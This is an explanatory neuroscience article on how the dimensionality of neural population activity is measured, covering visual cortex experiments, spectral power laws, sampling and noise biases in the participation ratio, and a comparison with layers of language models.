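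The number of dimensions also depends on which neurons the electrodes record. Each V1 neuron responds to one small patch of the visual field, its receptive field, and the size and scatter of these patches affect how similar the neurons' responses are. A large image may also affect the number of dimensions, because stimulation outside a neuron's receptive field tends to make V1 responses sparser, but Cowley and colleagues know of no general rule that relates sparseness to dimensionality. They therefore hold these factors fixed and compare dimensionality when only the stimulus changes.

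The result still depends on the particular movies. Gratings with several stripe widths would have raised the count for the gratings movie, and faster scene changes would probably have raised it for the natural one. The order does not depend on PCA, though. The researchers repeated the comparison with fractal dimension, which doesn't assume the cloud of points is flat, and found the same order for both the movies and the responses.

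### The same movies in two artificial networks

Cowley and colleagues also ran the stimuli shown to the monkeys through 100 simulated V1 neurons. Each simulated neuron applies a filter tuned to stripes of one orientation and width and a suppressive filter, then rescales the output and raises the result to a power. At every step, the model's responses to the three movies had the same order of dimensionality as the monkeys' responses. The last step substantially lowered all the dimensionality counts, because raising outputs to a power stretches the directions with the most variance more than the others. So two populations that receive the same input through the same filters can differ in dimensionality simply because of how each neuron's output is scaled.

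The researchers then altered the frames of the natural film:

- Lowering the contrast lowered the dimensionality. At zero contrast, only the average brightness of each frame is left, which is a single number.
- Scrambling the positions of the coarse and fine patterns in each frame, which destroys edges and textures, also lowered it.
- Starting from these scrambled images and weakening the coarse patterns until only white noise was left raised it again.

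The scrambled frames look more disorderly than the originals but produce fewer dimensions. Their coarse patterns make neighbouring pixels brighten and darken together, so a few directions account for most of the variance. How complex images look is therefore a poor guide to how many dimensions they produce.

The other artificial network was a deep convolutional network, trained on more than a million natural images to recognise what they show. Cowley and colleagues measured 100 units in each of several layers. In the first layer, the three movies ranked in the same order of dimensionality as in V1. In deeper layers, the dimensionality of the responses fell for gratings and noise but rose for the natural film. The effect of the input on dimensionality therefore depends on the layer, even within the same network. The early layers follow the statistics of the pixels, while the deeper ones respond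 increasingly to the kind of structure that the network learned from natural images, and white noise contains little of it.

Cowley and colleagues predict this for the chain of visual areas that leads from V1 towards object recognition. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* describes an opposing view, in which the dimensionality of natural images falls from one visual area to the next until only a few behaviourally useful dimensions remain. Human brain scans don't obviously fit that view either. Gauthaman, Ménard and Bonner (2025), in *Spatial-scale invariant properties of visual cortex in mammals*, report that responses to natural scenes are high-dimensional in both low-level and high-level visual regions. But each point in a scan pools the activity of many neurons, so the scans don't test the prediction for single neurons.

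### Thousands of images in mouse V1

The 750 frames of a 30-second movie are still a small sample of what an animal can see. In a study published in 2019, Stringer, Kenneth Harris and colleagues recorded 10,000 neurons in awake mice while showing them about 2,800 natural images, each twice.

They reported the whole list of eigenvalues rather than one number. The eigenvalues followed a power law, in which the nth eigenvalue is proportional to 1/n^α, with an exponent α close to 1. The tenth direction therefore has about a tenth of the variance of the first. Such a list has no clear cutoff between important and negligible dimensions. With 10,000 neurons and α = 1, the first ten directions hold about 30% of the variance. The next 90 hold about 23%, as do the next 900 and the remaining 9,000.

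Any single count therefore depends heavily on its definition. For the same list, the participation ratio is about 58, but it takes about 75 directions to reach half of the variance and about 3,760 to reach 90%. It would be correct to say that this population has 58 dimensions or nearly 4,000, and for such data the exponent is more informative than either number.

Stringer and colleagues then whitened natural scenes, adjusting them so that every direction in pixel space had the same variance. The 1/n decay in the cortical responses persisted, so it did not simply come from the pixels, whose variance also follows a power law in unaltered natural images. This doesn't contradict the higher count for white noise in Cowley and colleagues' model, because whitened scenes, unlike white noise, still contain edges.

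The exponent rose when the mice saw simpler sets of stimuli, although the neurons had not changed. These sets included images reduced to a few dimensions and drifting gratings that differed only in angle. A larger exponent means that the variance falls faster, so fewer directions account for most of it.

### Why simpler stimuli should give steeper spectra

Stringer and colleagues had predicted this from their theorem about smooth codes, in which a small change in the stimulus causes only a small change in the response. The eigenvalues of a smooth code must fall off at a minimum rate that depends on d, the number of dimensions in which the stimuli vary.

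Writing the response as a sum of waves over the set of stimuli shows why. Each wave adds a direction to the population activity, with a variance equal to the wave's eigenvalue. For gratings, the slowest wave rises and falls once as the angle goes round the circle, and a wave that rises and falls k times changes k times as fast. Sensitivity is the amount by which the response changes when the stimulus changes slightly, so each wave's contribution to the population's average squared sensitivity is proportional to its eigenvalue times k².

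The number of waves with a frequency up to k grows as k^d, because in d dimensions there are d separate frequencies to choose. Conversely, the nth wave has a frequency of about n^(1/d). If its eigenvalue is n^(−α), the total squared sensitivity is proportional to

Σ n^(−α) × n^(2/d)

This sum is finite only if α is greater than 1 + 2/d. Otherwise the fast waves dominate, and an arbitrarily small change in the stimulus can produce a large change in the response.

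For gratings, d is 1 and the exponent has to be above 3. The limit falls to 1.5 for images that vary in four dimensions and 1.25 for eight, and it approaches 1 for stimuli as varied as natural scenes. An exponent of about 1 for natural images would put V1 at the limit. Stringer and colleagues took this to mean that the code is efficient, spreading its variance over as many directions as it can while staying smooth.

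Like neural task complexity (NTC), the limit depends on both the range of the stimuli and the smoothness of the responses. But the NTC caps the number of dimensions for a given degree of smoothness, while this limit constrains how the tail of the spectrum behaves for any smooth code. The limit is also defined for infinitely many stimuli and neurons. In a recording with 2,800 images the sum is always finite, so the evidence has to come from extrapolating the measured trend.

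According to *AI-Discovered Tuning Equations Explain High-Dimensional Population Codes*, when neurons have the smooth, bell-shaped responses to angle that textbooks usually assume, the eigenvalues for gratings should fall exponentially, which is faster than any power law. But finely spaced gratings evoke power-law spectra in mouse V1. A one-dimensional set of stimuli therefore produces fewer dimensions than natural images do, as the theory requires, but more than the usual models of single neurons predict.

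### A second estimate from the same recordings

The exponent of 1 depends on the method of analysis. Pospisil and Pillow (2024), in *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, re-analysed the seven recordings of responses to natural images with a different method and found a different spectrum.

Part of a neuron's activity is unrelated to the image and differs between the two times the mouse sees it. Stringer and colleagues dealt with this using cross-validated PCA (cvPCA), which finds the main directions of the activity and then counts only the variance along them that the two presentations share. But the unrelated activity still affects which directions PCA finds. If it tilts the first component away from the direction in which the images cause the most variance, cvPCA underestimates the first eigenvalue and adds some of the missing variance to later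 ones.

Pospisil and Pillow used simulated data to test how much this matters. They took the estimated signal and noise from the real recordings, imposed a power law with a known exponent, and applied cvPCA. The method underestimated the exponent when signal and noise lay along the same directions, and underestimated it more when their directions were unrelated.

Their own estimator works without finding directions. It estimates the average of the eigenvalues, of their squares, of their cubes and so on, which is possible without bias even when there are fewer stimuli than neurons. It then finds a list of eigenvalues with those averages. In the real recordings, the averages did not fit a single power law but did fit a broken one, with an exponent of about 0.5 for roughly the first ten directions and about 1.2 for the rest. cvPCA had given an average exponent of 1.01 for the tail.

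Whether V1 now has more or fewer dimensions than the 1/n law implies depends on the count:

| | Power law with exponent 1 | Broken power law |
|---|---|---|
| Participation ratio | reference value | 1.68 times as high |
| Directions needed for 75% of the variance | 902 | 357 |

In the new estimate, the first ten directions hold about 30% of the variance, the same as under the 1/n law, but it is spread more evenly among them. The tenth eigenvalue is about a third of the first instead of a tenth. The participation ratio rises because it is most sensitive to the largest eigenvalues. The remaining 70% is spread over far fewer directions, so the number of directions needed to reach 75% of the variance falls by more than half.

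In the 2024 preprint, Pospisil and Pillow describe the dimensionality of V1 as lower than researchers had thought, but also as much higher than they had thought when measured by the participation ratio. The abstract of the journal version, *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex* (2025), calls the representation "substantially lower-dimensional". That phrase fits the tail of the spectrum, so a reader who compares it with a participation ratio from another study would draw the wrong conclusion.

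The new exponent weakens the claim that V1 is exactly at the limit of smoothness. An exponent of 1.2 is the limit for stimuli that vary in ten dimensions, and natural images vary in many more, so the code is smoother than it has to be. Pospisil and Pillow suggest that noise could also explain the steep spectrum. An efficient code averages over noisy input, which makes the spectrum steeper without a constraint on smoothness.

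Agreement between studies doesn't establish the exponent's value if they share an estimator. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* also reports an exponent close to 1, in macaques, but it uses cvPCA and only 166 neurons, and cautions that the value might change with more neurons. Different analyses do all find a long tail. Gauthaman, Ménard and Bonner (2024), in *Universality in mouse and human visual cortex*, describe stimulus-related variance as spread over thousands of dimensions in both species, and even the lower of the two counts in the table is 357.

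The broad effect of the stimuli on the exponent probably also holds after Pospisil and Pillow's correction to the tail. That correction is about 0.2, while the theoretical limits for natural images and gratings differ by 2, so an error of that size could not reverse their order. It could obscure the difference between stimulus sets that vary in four and in eight dimensions, whose limits are only 0.25 apart. The correction for natural images may also not be right for other stimuli.

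### The same task on correct and incorrect trials

Rigotti and colleagues (2013) recorded neurons in the prefrontal cortex, an area involved in memory and planning, while monkeys remembered sequences of objects. They measured dimensionality by how many ways a linear classifier, which weights each neuron's activity and compares the sum with a threshold, could divide the task's conditions into two groups.

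For example, a stimulus might be either red or green and either round or square. If one neuron fires for red and another for round, the four conditions form the corners of a square in the plane of the two firing rates. There are 16 ways to sort four conditions into two groups, and a straight line can produce 14 of them. It can't separate red-round and green-square from the other two conditions, because each pair is at opposite corners. Adding a third neuron that fires only for red-round lifts one corner out of the plane. The four points now span three dimensions, and a flat surface can produce all 16 groupings.

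The third neuron has nonlinear mixed selectivity, meaning that its response to a combination is not the sum of its responses to the parts. *Distributed processing of color and form in the visual cortex*, describing results from Rigotti and colleagues, explains that such neurons raise the dimensionality of a population. Neurons that respond to only one property, or to a sum of several, do not. The paper also explains that the number of possible classifications grows exponentially with the dimensionality, so the logarithm of that number can serve as a dimension count.

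By this measure, the dimensionality of the prefrontal recordings was close to its maximum, the number of task conditions. The value therefore depends on the task as well as the cortex. It shows that the neurons distinguished nearly all the conditions, but not how many more they could have distinguished if the monkeys had learned a task with twice as many.

When the monkeys made mistakes, the dimensionality collapsed. The neurons and task conditions were the same as on correct trials, so the input doesn't account for the difference. Measured dimensionality can therefore change with the animal's state even when the stimuli stay the same. If an analysis pools correct and incorrect trials, or if one set of stimuli causes more errors than another, part of an apparent effect of the stimuli could come from differences in performance.

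*A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* later reported a similar result in mice, using a different measure. The mice had to combine two visual cues to decide which way to turn, and the correct turn depended on the combination in the same way as the grouping of opposite corners. Neurons in the retrosplenial cortex, an area involved in navigation, carried 86% less information about the combination on error trials. V1 neurons showed a similar but smaller drop. The mice completed error trials about as quickly as correct ones, so it is less likely that they had stopped paying attention. The study measured information in single cells, not the dimensionality of the population, but it examined the combined signal that raises dimensionality in Rigotti and colleagues' account.

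A lapse in memory could produce both the loss of dimensions and the mistakes, so neither result shows that the loss caused the mistakes. High-dimensional representations make it easy to separate conditions in arbitrary ways, but low-dimensional ones make it easier to generalise from some conditions to others (Fusi, Miller and Rigotti, 2016). A network can therefore have low dimensionality on a set of inputs because it represents them as variations of one thing.

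### Ordinary and random text in language models

Language models remove several of these difficulties. Researchers can record every unit, and the same text always produces the same activations, with no effects from fatigue or distraction. So if a layer's dimensionality changes when the text changes, the text caused the change.

*Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (2024) measured the intrinsic dimension of the activations in each layer of several models. Intrinsic dimension was orders of magnitude lower than the number of units in every layer, but it rose to a peak in the intermediate layers and then fell. The peak occurred across models and ordinary texts, but it was much smaller when the input was shuffled text.

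Shuffling keeps the vocabulary but destroys the grammar and meaning. It also makes each word harder to predict from the ones before it, so by a simple measure of variety, shuffled text is the more complex input. The layer's dimensionality did not go up, so it doesn't just follow the variety of the input. Similarly, in the deep convolutional network, the white-noise movie had by far the most pixel dimensions but lost neural dimensions in the deeper layers. In both networks, the later processing seems to produce many dimensions only for inputs with the structure the network was trained on.

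The study's results for untrained models also support this reading. These models have the same architecture but random weights, and they showed no peak. So the text and architecture are not enough to produce the peak, and its full height requires both training and meaningful text. The peak also marks roughly where the activations become useful for other purposes. Representations before it did poorly on tests for information about syntax and meaning, while those after it did fairly well.

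Shuffling the text lowered the intrinsic dimension of the activations, but it might not lower a linear count. As in the corridor example, the activations for shuffled text might spread over many linear directions and still have a low intrinsic dimension. In V1, by contrast, the ranking of the three movies by dimensionality was the same for a linear and a nonlinear measure.

The choice between counts matters even more when researchers compare or combine different kinds of text. Suppose that the activations for legal documents have equal variance in 100 directions, and that the activations for recipes have the same variance in the same directions. Each has a participation ratio of 100. The two clouds may still have different centres, as the responses to Cowley and colleagues' three movies did. If the centres are as far apart as two typical tokens within one cloud, along a direction that neither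 cloud uses, the line between them has 50 times the variance of any other direction. For an equal mixture of the two texts, the participation ratio is

(100 + 50)² / (100 + 50²) ≈ 8.7

Adding a second genre lowered the participation ratio from 100 to less than 9, although the model now uses 101 directions instead of 100. If the two genres had shared a centre and used separate sets of 100 directions, the mixture would have a participation ratio of 200. More varied text can therefore raise or lower the participation ratio. Subtracting each genre's average before pooling removes the effect of the centres and returns the participation ratio in the first example to 100, but it also discards the direction that best distinguishes the two genres.

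Fine-tuning a model, which means training it further, changes its weights. If researchers fine-tune two models on different collections of text and measure each on its own collection, a difference in dimensionality could come from the weights or the text. To separate these effects, they have to run both collections through both models, much as the study of random text ran the same ordinary text through trained and untrained networks.

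## How many neurons and stimuli does a stable estimate need?

Two collections of text may give different dimension counts in the same model only because one collection is larger. A small sample lowers the participation ratio even when the network and the kind of input stay the same. Before researchers attribute a difference to the kind of input, they need to know how much the smaller sample alone would lower the count.

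### Random patterns in a limited recording

The simplest case is a population with no structure. Suppose each of P stimuli evokes a random pattern in which every neuron's response is drawn independently with mean 0 and variance 1. Across a very large population, any two such patterns are almost exactly perpendicular, so the participation ratio is P. Recording only M neurons gives a lower participation ratio.

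Gao and colleagues calculate it from the known distribution of eigenvalues in large random matrices, but the condition matrix gives the same result more directly. Its entry for two stimuli is the similarity of their patterns, which is an average of M products, one per neuron. The P diagonal entries are close to 1. The others ought to be 0, but an average of M random products typically misses 0 by about 1/√M, so their squares average 1/M. There are about P² of them, which gives:

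PR = P² / (P + P²/M) = P / (1 + P/M)

With 1,000 neurons, 100 stimuli give a participation ratio of 91, 1,000 stimuli give 500, and 10,000 stimuli give 909. With unlimited neurons, 10,000 stimuli would have given 10,000.

The formula can also be written as 1/PR = 1/P + 1/M, so swapping the number of stimuli and the number of neurons doesn't change the result. A hundred neurons and 1,000 stimuli also give 91. Adding stimuli helps little once there are far fewer neurons than stimuli, and vice versa.

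Gao and colleagues suggest using this value as a null model for experiments with separate stimuli, after scaling all the response patterns to the same length. A measured value well below it means the patterns resemble one another more than random ones would. The mouse V1 experiment used 10,000 neurons and 2,800 images, which gives a null value of about 2,190, while the 1/n spectrum reported there implies a participation ratio below 60. A value above the null suggests that the circuit keeps its responses more distinct than random ones would be. In an extreme case, the 100 corridor neurons that each fire at their own spot have a participation ratio of 99, because no neuron responds at two spots. The null value for 100 neurons and 100 spots is about 50.

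Gao and colleagues take a low value as a sign that the circuit may be constraining the activity. But the stimuli could also be responsible, since a thousand photographs of one face would evoke similar patterns in most circuits. The null model also doesn't suit continuous movements, because neighbouring moments resemble each other. Neural task complexity (NTC) is the better comparison for those.

### Equal dimensionality, unequal samples

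Most populations do have structure, and their participation ratio approaches some finite value D as the numbers of stimuli and neurons grow. Chun and colleagues find that the uncorrected ratio then follows

1/PR ≈ 1/P + 1/M + 1/D

on average, provided that P, M and D are all large and that neither the stimuli nor the neurons differ much in overall response strength. The random patterns are the case where D is infinite.

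Suppose a layer of a language model has a true dimensionality of 200 for both legal documents and recipes, and enough units that 1/M is negligible. A sample of 100 legal documents gives a participation ratio of about 67, while 1,000 recipes give about 167. The difference comes entirely from the sample sizes. Using 100 of each would remove it, but equal samples can hide real differences. If the true values were 200 and 400, samples of 100 would give about 67 and 80, so a twofold difference would shrink to about 20%.

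If too few neurons are recorded, the count levels off below the true value, so adding stimuli until it levels off, as researchers often do to check a count, can also mislead. With a true dimensionality D of 50 and 100 recorded neurons, the count levels off at about 33 however many stimuli the experimenter adds. Getting within 10% of the true value would take about 900 stimuli and 900 neurons, or 18 times D for each. If one of the two is unlimited, nine times D is enough for the other. Similarly, in Gao and colleagues' simulations, the count levelled off once the number of neurons was about ten times the dimensionality.

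The recording from monkey G has 42 neurons, about nine times its measured dimensionality of 4.6. The formula is only rough for such small numbers, but it suggests that recording more neurons of the same kind would raise the measured dimensionality to about 5.2. A small part of the gap between monkey G's dimensionality and its NTC may therefore come from recording too few neurons.

### Removing the bias

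The uncorrected ratio is too low because it squares estimated similarities, which makes errors in either direction positive. Suppose two stimuli have a true similarity of 0, and the experimenter records two neurons. For each neuron, the product of its responses to the two stimuli is equally likely to be +1 or −1. The average of the two products is 0 half the time, 1 a quarter of the time and −1 a quarter of the time. The square of that average is therefore 0.5 on average, although the true squared similarity is 0.

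The error arises because squaring the average multiplies each neuron's product by itself, and the result is always positive. Multiplying only the products of different neurons gives 1, −1, −1 or 1, and these average 0. A single estimate can still be far off, but it can now be too low as well as too high.

Using a limited number of stimuli causes the same problem. With P stimuli, 1/P of all pairs match a stimulus with itself, and these pairs have high similarity. Their share would be negligible with unlimited stimuli. Chun and colleagues therefore estimate both the numerator and the denominator of the participation ratio from terms in which no stimulus and no neuron appears twice. The ratio of two unbiased estimates is itself slightly biased, but this matters only for very small samples.

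They tested this on simulated data with 50 true dimensions, varying the number of stimuli with neurons fixed at 100, and the number of neurons with stimuli fixed at 200. With 100 neurons, 200 stimuli and no noise, the formula above predicts an uncorrected ratio of about 29. The corrected estimate stayed close to 50 over wide ranges of neuron and stimulus counts.

They also used four sets of brain recordings, from mice, macaques and humans looking at natural images. Nobody knows the true dimensionality of these recordings, so they checked whether part of the data gave the same estimate as the whole. The fully corrected estimate changed least. Correcting only for the stimuli made the estimate stable as stimuli were added, but it still changed with the number of neurons. In Llama 3, where the researchers recorded every unit, correcting for the units made almost no difference, so correcting for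 the sentences alone was nearly as good as correcting for both. With a tenth of the sentences, the uncorrected ratio still showed the broad rise and fall across layers but hid some finer differences between them.

The method requires very little knowledge of the activity, but it assumes that the stimuli and neurons are independent random draws. Successive frames of a film or moments of a reach are not independent. The correction also can't make up for kinds of text or images that are missing from the sample.

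### Noise pushes the other way

Noise raises the participation ratio. For example, suppose the signal in 1,000 neurons occupies ten equally strong dimensions, and each neuron has independent noise with the same variance as its signal. If the total signal variance is 1,000, each signal dimension has a variance of 100, and the noise adds 1 to every one of the 1,000 directions. With unlimited stimuli, the ratio is

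(10 × 101 + 990 × 1)² / (10 × 101² + 990 × 1²) ≈ 39

The noise doubles the total variance, which quadruples the numerator, but it hardly changes the denominator because it is spread so thinly over the directions. If the experimenter showed only about 14 stimuli, the count would fall back to roughly 10, the correct value, but only because the large error from having too few stimuli would cancel the large error from noise.

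Averaging over repeated trials reduces the effect of noise only gradually. In this example, averaging two trials lowers the count from 39 to 22, and averaging ten lowers it to 12. Chun and colleagues instead multiply responses from one trial by responses from another. The noise on the two trials is independent and averages zero, so two trials are enough to remove its contribution to these products on average.

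Every repetition of a stimulus takes time that could go to a new one. In the Simons Foundation's account of the mouse V1 experiment, Marius Pachitariu explains that two presentations per image were too few to tell which images a neuron preferred. But they were enough to estimate how much of the neuron's variance was signal, which a dimension count requires.

Multiplying the responses from two trials does not remove disturbances that persist from one trial to the next, such as a slow drift in the recording or a change in how strongly all the neurons respond. Chun and colleagues suggest averaging over many pairs of trials. That should work for a drift that fades between distant trials, but not for a disturbance that recurs each time the stimulus appears, as changes in blood flow can in brain scans.

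Noise can also inflate estimates of intrinsic dimension. A common method, TwoNN, uses the distances from each point to its two nearest neighbours, and according to Chun and colleagues it depends little on sample size. But at such short distances, noise, which extends in every direction, can outweigh the shape of the underlying set. In their simulation, TwoNN greatly overestimated the true dimension, while the corrected participation ratio, applied within small neighbourhoods, recovered it. In recordings from macaque V1, this local version of the ratio gave a much lower estimate than TwoNN.

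### How many neurons preserve the shape?

A recording can give the right number of dimensions and still distort the geometry of the activity, for example by making two phases of a reach look more alike than they are. Gao and colleagues measure this distortion by comparing the distance between each pair of activity patterns in the recorded neurons with their distance in the whole circuit, after adjusting for the smaller number of neurons. They take the largest error over all pairs and define the distortion ε as the level that this error stays below in 95% of random samples of neurons.

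The squared distance between two patterns is a sum over neurons. A random sample of M neurons estimates it with a relative error that shrinks as 1/√M, so halving the error takes four times as many neurons. The number of pairs matters much less, because the chance of a large error for any one pair falls exponentially with M. Each tenfold increase in the number of distinct patterns therefore adds only a fixed number of neurons to the requirement. The NTC roughly measures how many distinct patterns there are, so the required number of neurons grows with its logarithm.

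This argument comes from the mathematics of random projections, in which each measurement is a random weighted sum of all the neurons. Gao and colleagues argue that recording individual neurons works about as well if the activity is spread over many neurons without favouring any. From simulations of smooth random activity, they obtained the rule

M = (log₁₀ NTC + 3.5K) / ε²

where K is the number of task parameters. The number of neurons in the whole circuit does not appear. Published theorems include a term that grows with its logarithm, but in the simulations the distortion stopped rising once the circuit had about 10,000 neurons.

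For a monkey reaching to all points on a sphere, K is 3 (time and two angles) and Gao and colleagues' NTC is 25.4. Keeping distortion to 20% then requires 25 × (1.4 + 10.5), or about 300 neurons. Covering the sphere once instead of twice halves the NTC but only lowers the required number of neurons from 298 to 290.

The number of parameters accounts for about 260 of the 300 neurons required. A tenfold increase in NTC would add 25 neurons, while one more parameter would add nearly 90 even if the NTC stayed the same. Lowering the distortion to 10% would raise the total to about 1,200. The simulations covered only one and two parameters, so the figure for three is an extrapolation.

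By the same rule, limiting distortion to 20% for the flat reaches would take about 200 neurons. Monkey H's 109 neurons correspond to about 27% distortion and monkey G's 42 to about 43%. These are errors for the worst pair, and most distances would be more accurate. Still, a stable dimension count can require far fewer neurons than preserving distances accurately.

Gao and colleagues could not compare their recordings with the whole motor cortex, so they treated the recorded neurons as the whole circuit and drew smaller samples from them. The number of neurons needed for a given distortion rose in proportion to the logarithm of the reach segment's duration, as predicted. Random samples of neurons did almost as well as random weighted sums. These results support the form of the rule, but with 109 neurons they could not test whether it holds for hundreds of millions.

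The rule also depends on activity being widely spread. In the corridor example, only one neuron fires at each spot, so an experimenter who records half the neurons sees no activity at half the spots. In simulated networks with less extreme sparseness, the number of neurons needed was higher but still grew logarithmically. The monkeys' neural activity was only slightly sparser than random activity.

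### Extrapolating beyond the recording

When measured dimensionality is still rising after all the data have been used, researchers can try to estimate where it would level off. Lehky, Kiani and colleagues (2014), in *Dimensionality of object representations in monkey inferotemporal cortex*, did this for an area involved in recognising objects, using the responses of single cells to photographs of varied objects. They estimated that the dimensionality would approach 93, with a standard deviation of 11, given unlimited neurons and images. They interpret this as about 100 independent features. The estimate was much lower than the dimensionality of the photographs.

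The formula for 1/PR gives a simple example of such an extrapolation. If, with unlimited stimuli, 100 neurons give a participation ratio of 33.3 and 200 give 40, then 1/PR falls from 0.030 to 0.025 as the number of neurons, M, doubles. Plotting 1/PR against 1/M and extending the line to 1/M = 0 gives 0.020, or 50 dimensions. This assumes that the trend stays straight and that the unrecorded neurons resemble the recorded ones. Chun and colleagues call Lehky and colleagues' extrapolation ad hoc. Even if it is accurate, the estimate of 93 dimensions applies to object photographs, and other images could give a different limit.

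Another approach is to extrapolate with a model of the circuit. Williamson, Cowley and colleagues (2016), in *Scaling Properties of Dimensionality Reduction for Neural Populations and Network Models*, studied fluctuations that neurons share. According to the Simons Foundation, they found similar dimensions in subsets of their data and in the full set of 80 neurons and 1,200 trials. They then "recorded" many more neurons in a simulated network with clustered neurons, because it resembled the real data more closely than a randomly connected one. The 80 neurons seemed sufficient to find the most prominent dimensions of spontaneous activity. This conclusion assumes that cortex still resembles the clustered network at larger sizes, and Byron Yu, one of the researchers, cautioned that they could not prove it without recording from thousands of neurons.

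*Strong and localized recurrence controls the dimensionality of neural activity* extrapolates directly from the measured covariances, assuming that their statistics would stay constant in a larger local population. Dimensionality then grows more slowly than the number of neurons. The reason is easiest to see when all neurons have the same variance. If r² is the average squared correlation between two neurons, then

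PR = M / (1 + (M − 1)r²)

With r² = 0.01, the participation ratio is 50 for 100 neurons and 99 for 10,000, and it can't exceed 100 however many neurons are recorded. Assuming a constant r² therefore guarantees that the ratio levels off. If more distant neurons are less correlated, r² falls as the recording expands, and the limit rises.

### A count that keeps growing

Manley, Demas and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous, cortex-wide and cellular-resolution neuronal population dynamics reveal an unbounded scaling*, imaged up to a million neurons across the mouse cortex. The number of dimensions kept growing with the number of neurons. Half of the variance lay within 16 dimensions related to the animal's behaviour. The other dimensions had no immediate behavioural counterpart, and the researchers attribute them to internal variables, some of which may be cognitive.

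Alipasha Vaziri, who led the work, says in Rockefeller University's *Innovative microscopy tech answers fundamental questions* that earlier ideas about the brain's dimensionality may reflect recordings with too few neurons. That seems to conflict with Gao and colleagues' claim that recording all of motor cortex would add little, but the participation ratio of Manley and colleagues' data also has a limit. If 16 directions hold half of the variance, the sum of the squared eigenvalues is at least 1/64 of the square of their sum, so the ratio can't exceed 64. The growth must therefore be in the number of weaker dimensions, which barely affect the participation ratio.

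"Unbounded" means that the count had not levelled off at a million neurons. Extending the trend assumes that additional neurons keep revealing new shared patterns. The count must eventually stop growing, because the cortex has a finite number of neurons and any recording has a finite number of time points. Larger recordings may also make weak patterns easier to distinguish from noise, so some of the growth may come from detecting dimensions that smaller recordings already contained.

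The NTC bound limits a different quantity, the participation ratio of trial-averaged activity. Trial averaging leaves out the kind of internal fluctuations that Manley and colleagues think produce the additional dimensions. Their recordings also span many cortical areas, while Gao and colleagues extend the bound to unrecorded neurons only within a single, well-mixed area. Even for one area, the bound would be much higher for a long recording than for a reaching movement. An hour of activity with a correlation time of one second would have an NTC of about 2,900.

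Finding internal states in unaveraged activity requires many neurons and a long recording. Gao and colleagues report that in their earlier analysis of model circuits, the number of neurons and the length of the recording, measured in correlation times, each had to exceed the dimensionality of those states. Their product must also be large enough to overcome the noise, so above those minimums, a longer recording can partly make up for having fewer neurons.

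## When is the limit in the circuit rather than in the task?

Measured dimensionality can stay low even with enough neurons and stimuli. *Neural manifold under plasticity in a goal driven learning behaviour* gives two possible reasons: most experiments are themselves low-dimensional, and structured connections between neurons can also keep activity in a few patterns. Gao and colleagues call a population circuit-limited only if its dimensionality is far below both the number of neurons and the neural task complexity (NTC). That comparison needs trial-averaged activity and a task whose parameters are known. Other experiments test the circuit's contribution more directly, for example by recording without a task or by rewarding an animal for activity it does not normally produce.

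### Fewer dimensions with a taste than without one

In *Stimuli reduce the dimensionality of cortical activity*, Mazzucato, Fontanini and La Camera found that activity in the gustatory cortex, which processes taste, had more dimensions without a stimulus than with one. If the input alone set the dimensionality, activity should have the fewest dimensions without a stimulus. They recorded neurons while a tube delivered drops of salty, sweet, sour or bitter solution into a rat's mouth, and compared the five seconds after each drop with five seconds of ongoing activity before the next cue or taste.

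The recordings came from 27 groups of three to nine neurons. The researchers computed the participation ratio for ongoing activity and for each taste separately, and did the same in a simulated network:

| | Ongoing activity | After one taste |
|---|---|---|
| Rats: average participation ratio | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| Rats: dimensions added per extra neuron | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Model: average participation ratio | 2.9 | 2.4 |
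| Model: dimensions added per extra neuron | 0.36 | 0.12 |

Mazzucato and colleagues had at least 73 trials per group for the rats' ongoing activity but only 7 to 11 for each taste, and a smaller sample lowers the participation ratio. The difference in that ratio remained when they matched the number and length of the trials.

Their model has 5,000 neurons. Most of the excitatory neurons belong to 30 clusters, with stronger connections within clusters than between them. Without a stimulus, the clusters switch on and off at random, so many combinations of active clusters occur. A taste mostly activates the clusters that respond to it, so fewer combinations occur and the neurons become more correlated. The researchers did not tune the model to produce this drop in dimensionality.

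The clusters also set a ceiling. When all neurons have the same variance, the participation ratio of a large population can't exceed 1 divided by the average squared correlation between neurons. Suppose there are Q equal clusters, with a correlation of ρ between neurons in the same cluster and 0 between neurons in different ones. Two neurons picked at random share a cluster with probability 1/Q, so the average squared correlation is ρ²/Q, and

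participation ratio ≤ Q/ρ²

In the simulations, the typical correlation within a cluster was 0.92, so 30 clusters give a ceiling of about 35. The ceiling is close to the number of clusters only because neurons in the same cluster are so strongly correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, the ceiling would be 120.

The rat recordings can't confirm that ceiling, because with at most nine neurons per group, dimensionality was still rising in proportion to the number of neurons. Clusters should also produce a small set of very highly correlated pairs, and no such set is clearly visible in the data. The model predicts that dimensionality would abruptly stop growing if an experimenter recorded one neuron from every cluster before taking a second from any, but Mazzucato and colleagues think such a recording is beyond current methods. The recordings do show that a stimulus can lower dimensionality, but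 the limit set by the wiring remains a prediction of the model.

This result is compatible with Cowley and colleagues' finding that more varied stimuli raise dimensionality in V1, because they compared sets of stimuli with one another, whereas the rat study compared a single stimulus with none. Mazzucato and colleagues illustrate the difference with three simulated neurons. Each of two stimuli moves the activity along its own line, so the activity during either one has about one dimension. The activity across both stimuli has a dimensionality of 1.7, close to the 1.8 of ongoing activity. Four real tastes would add fewer dimensions than four separate lines, because 35% of the neurons responded to all four tastes and only 17% to just one.

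### Many dimensions with no task at all

A second argument against attributing the limit to the task comes from spontaneous activity. In another 2019 study, *Spontaneous behaviors drive multidimensional, brainwide activity*, Stringer and colleagues recorded more than 10,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice that sat or ran in darkness or in front of a grey screen.

To separate shared activity from noise, they split the neurons into two groups in different places and looked for patterns in one group that rose and fell with patterns in the other. They then tested these pairs on moments they had not used to find them, a check that noise independent in each neuron would fail. About 100 dimensions passed reliably, with no image on the screen and no task.

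The variance follows a power law, as it does for responses to natural images, here with an exponent of about 1.14. The first 1,000 eigenvalues of such a power law give a participation ratio of only about 17, so the ratio would mostly miss the long tail of weak but reliable directions.

Trial averaging would remove nearly all of this activity. Gao and colleagues averaged about 147 reaches per direction for monkey H, which would leave less than 1% of the variance of any fluctuation that is independent across trials. A population can therefore be task-limited by their definition and still vary along a hundred other dimensions on single trials.

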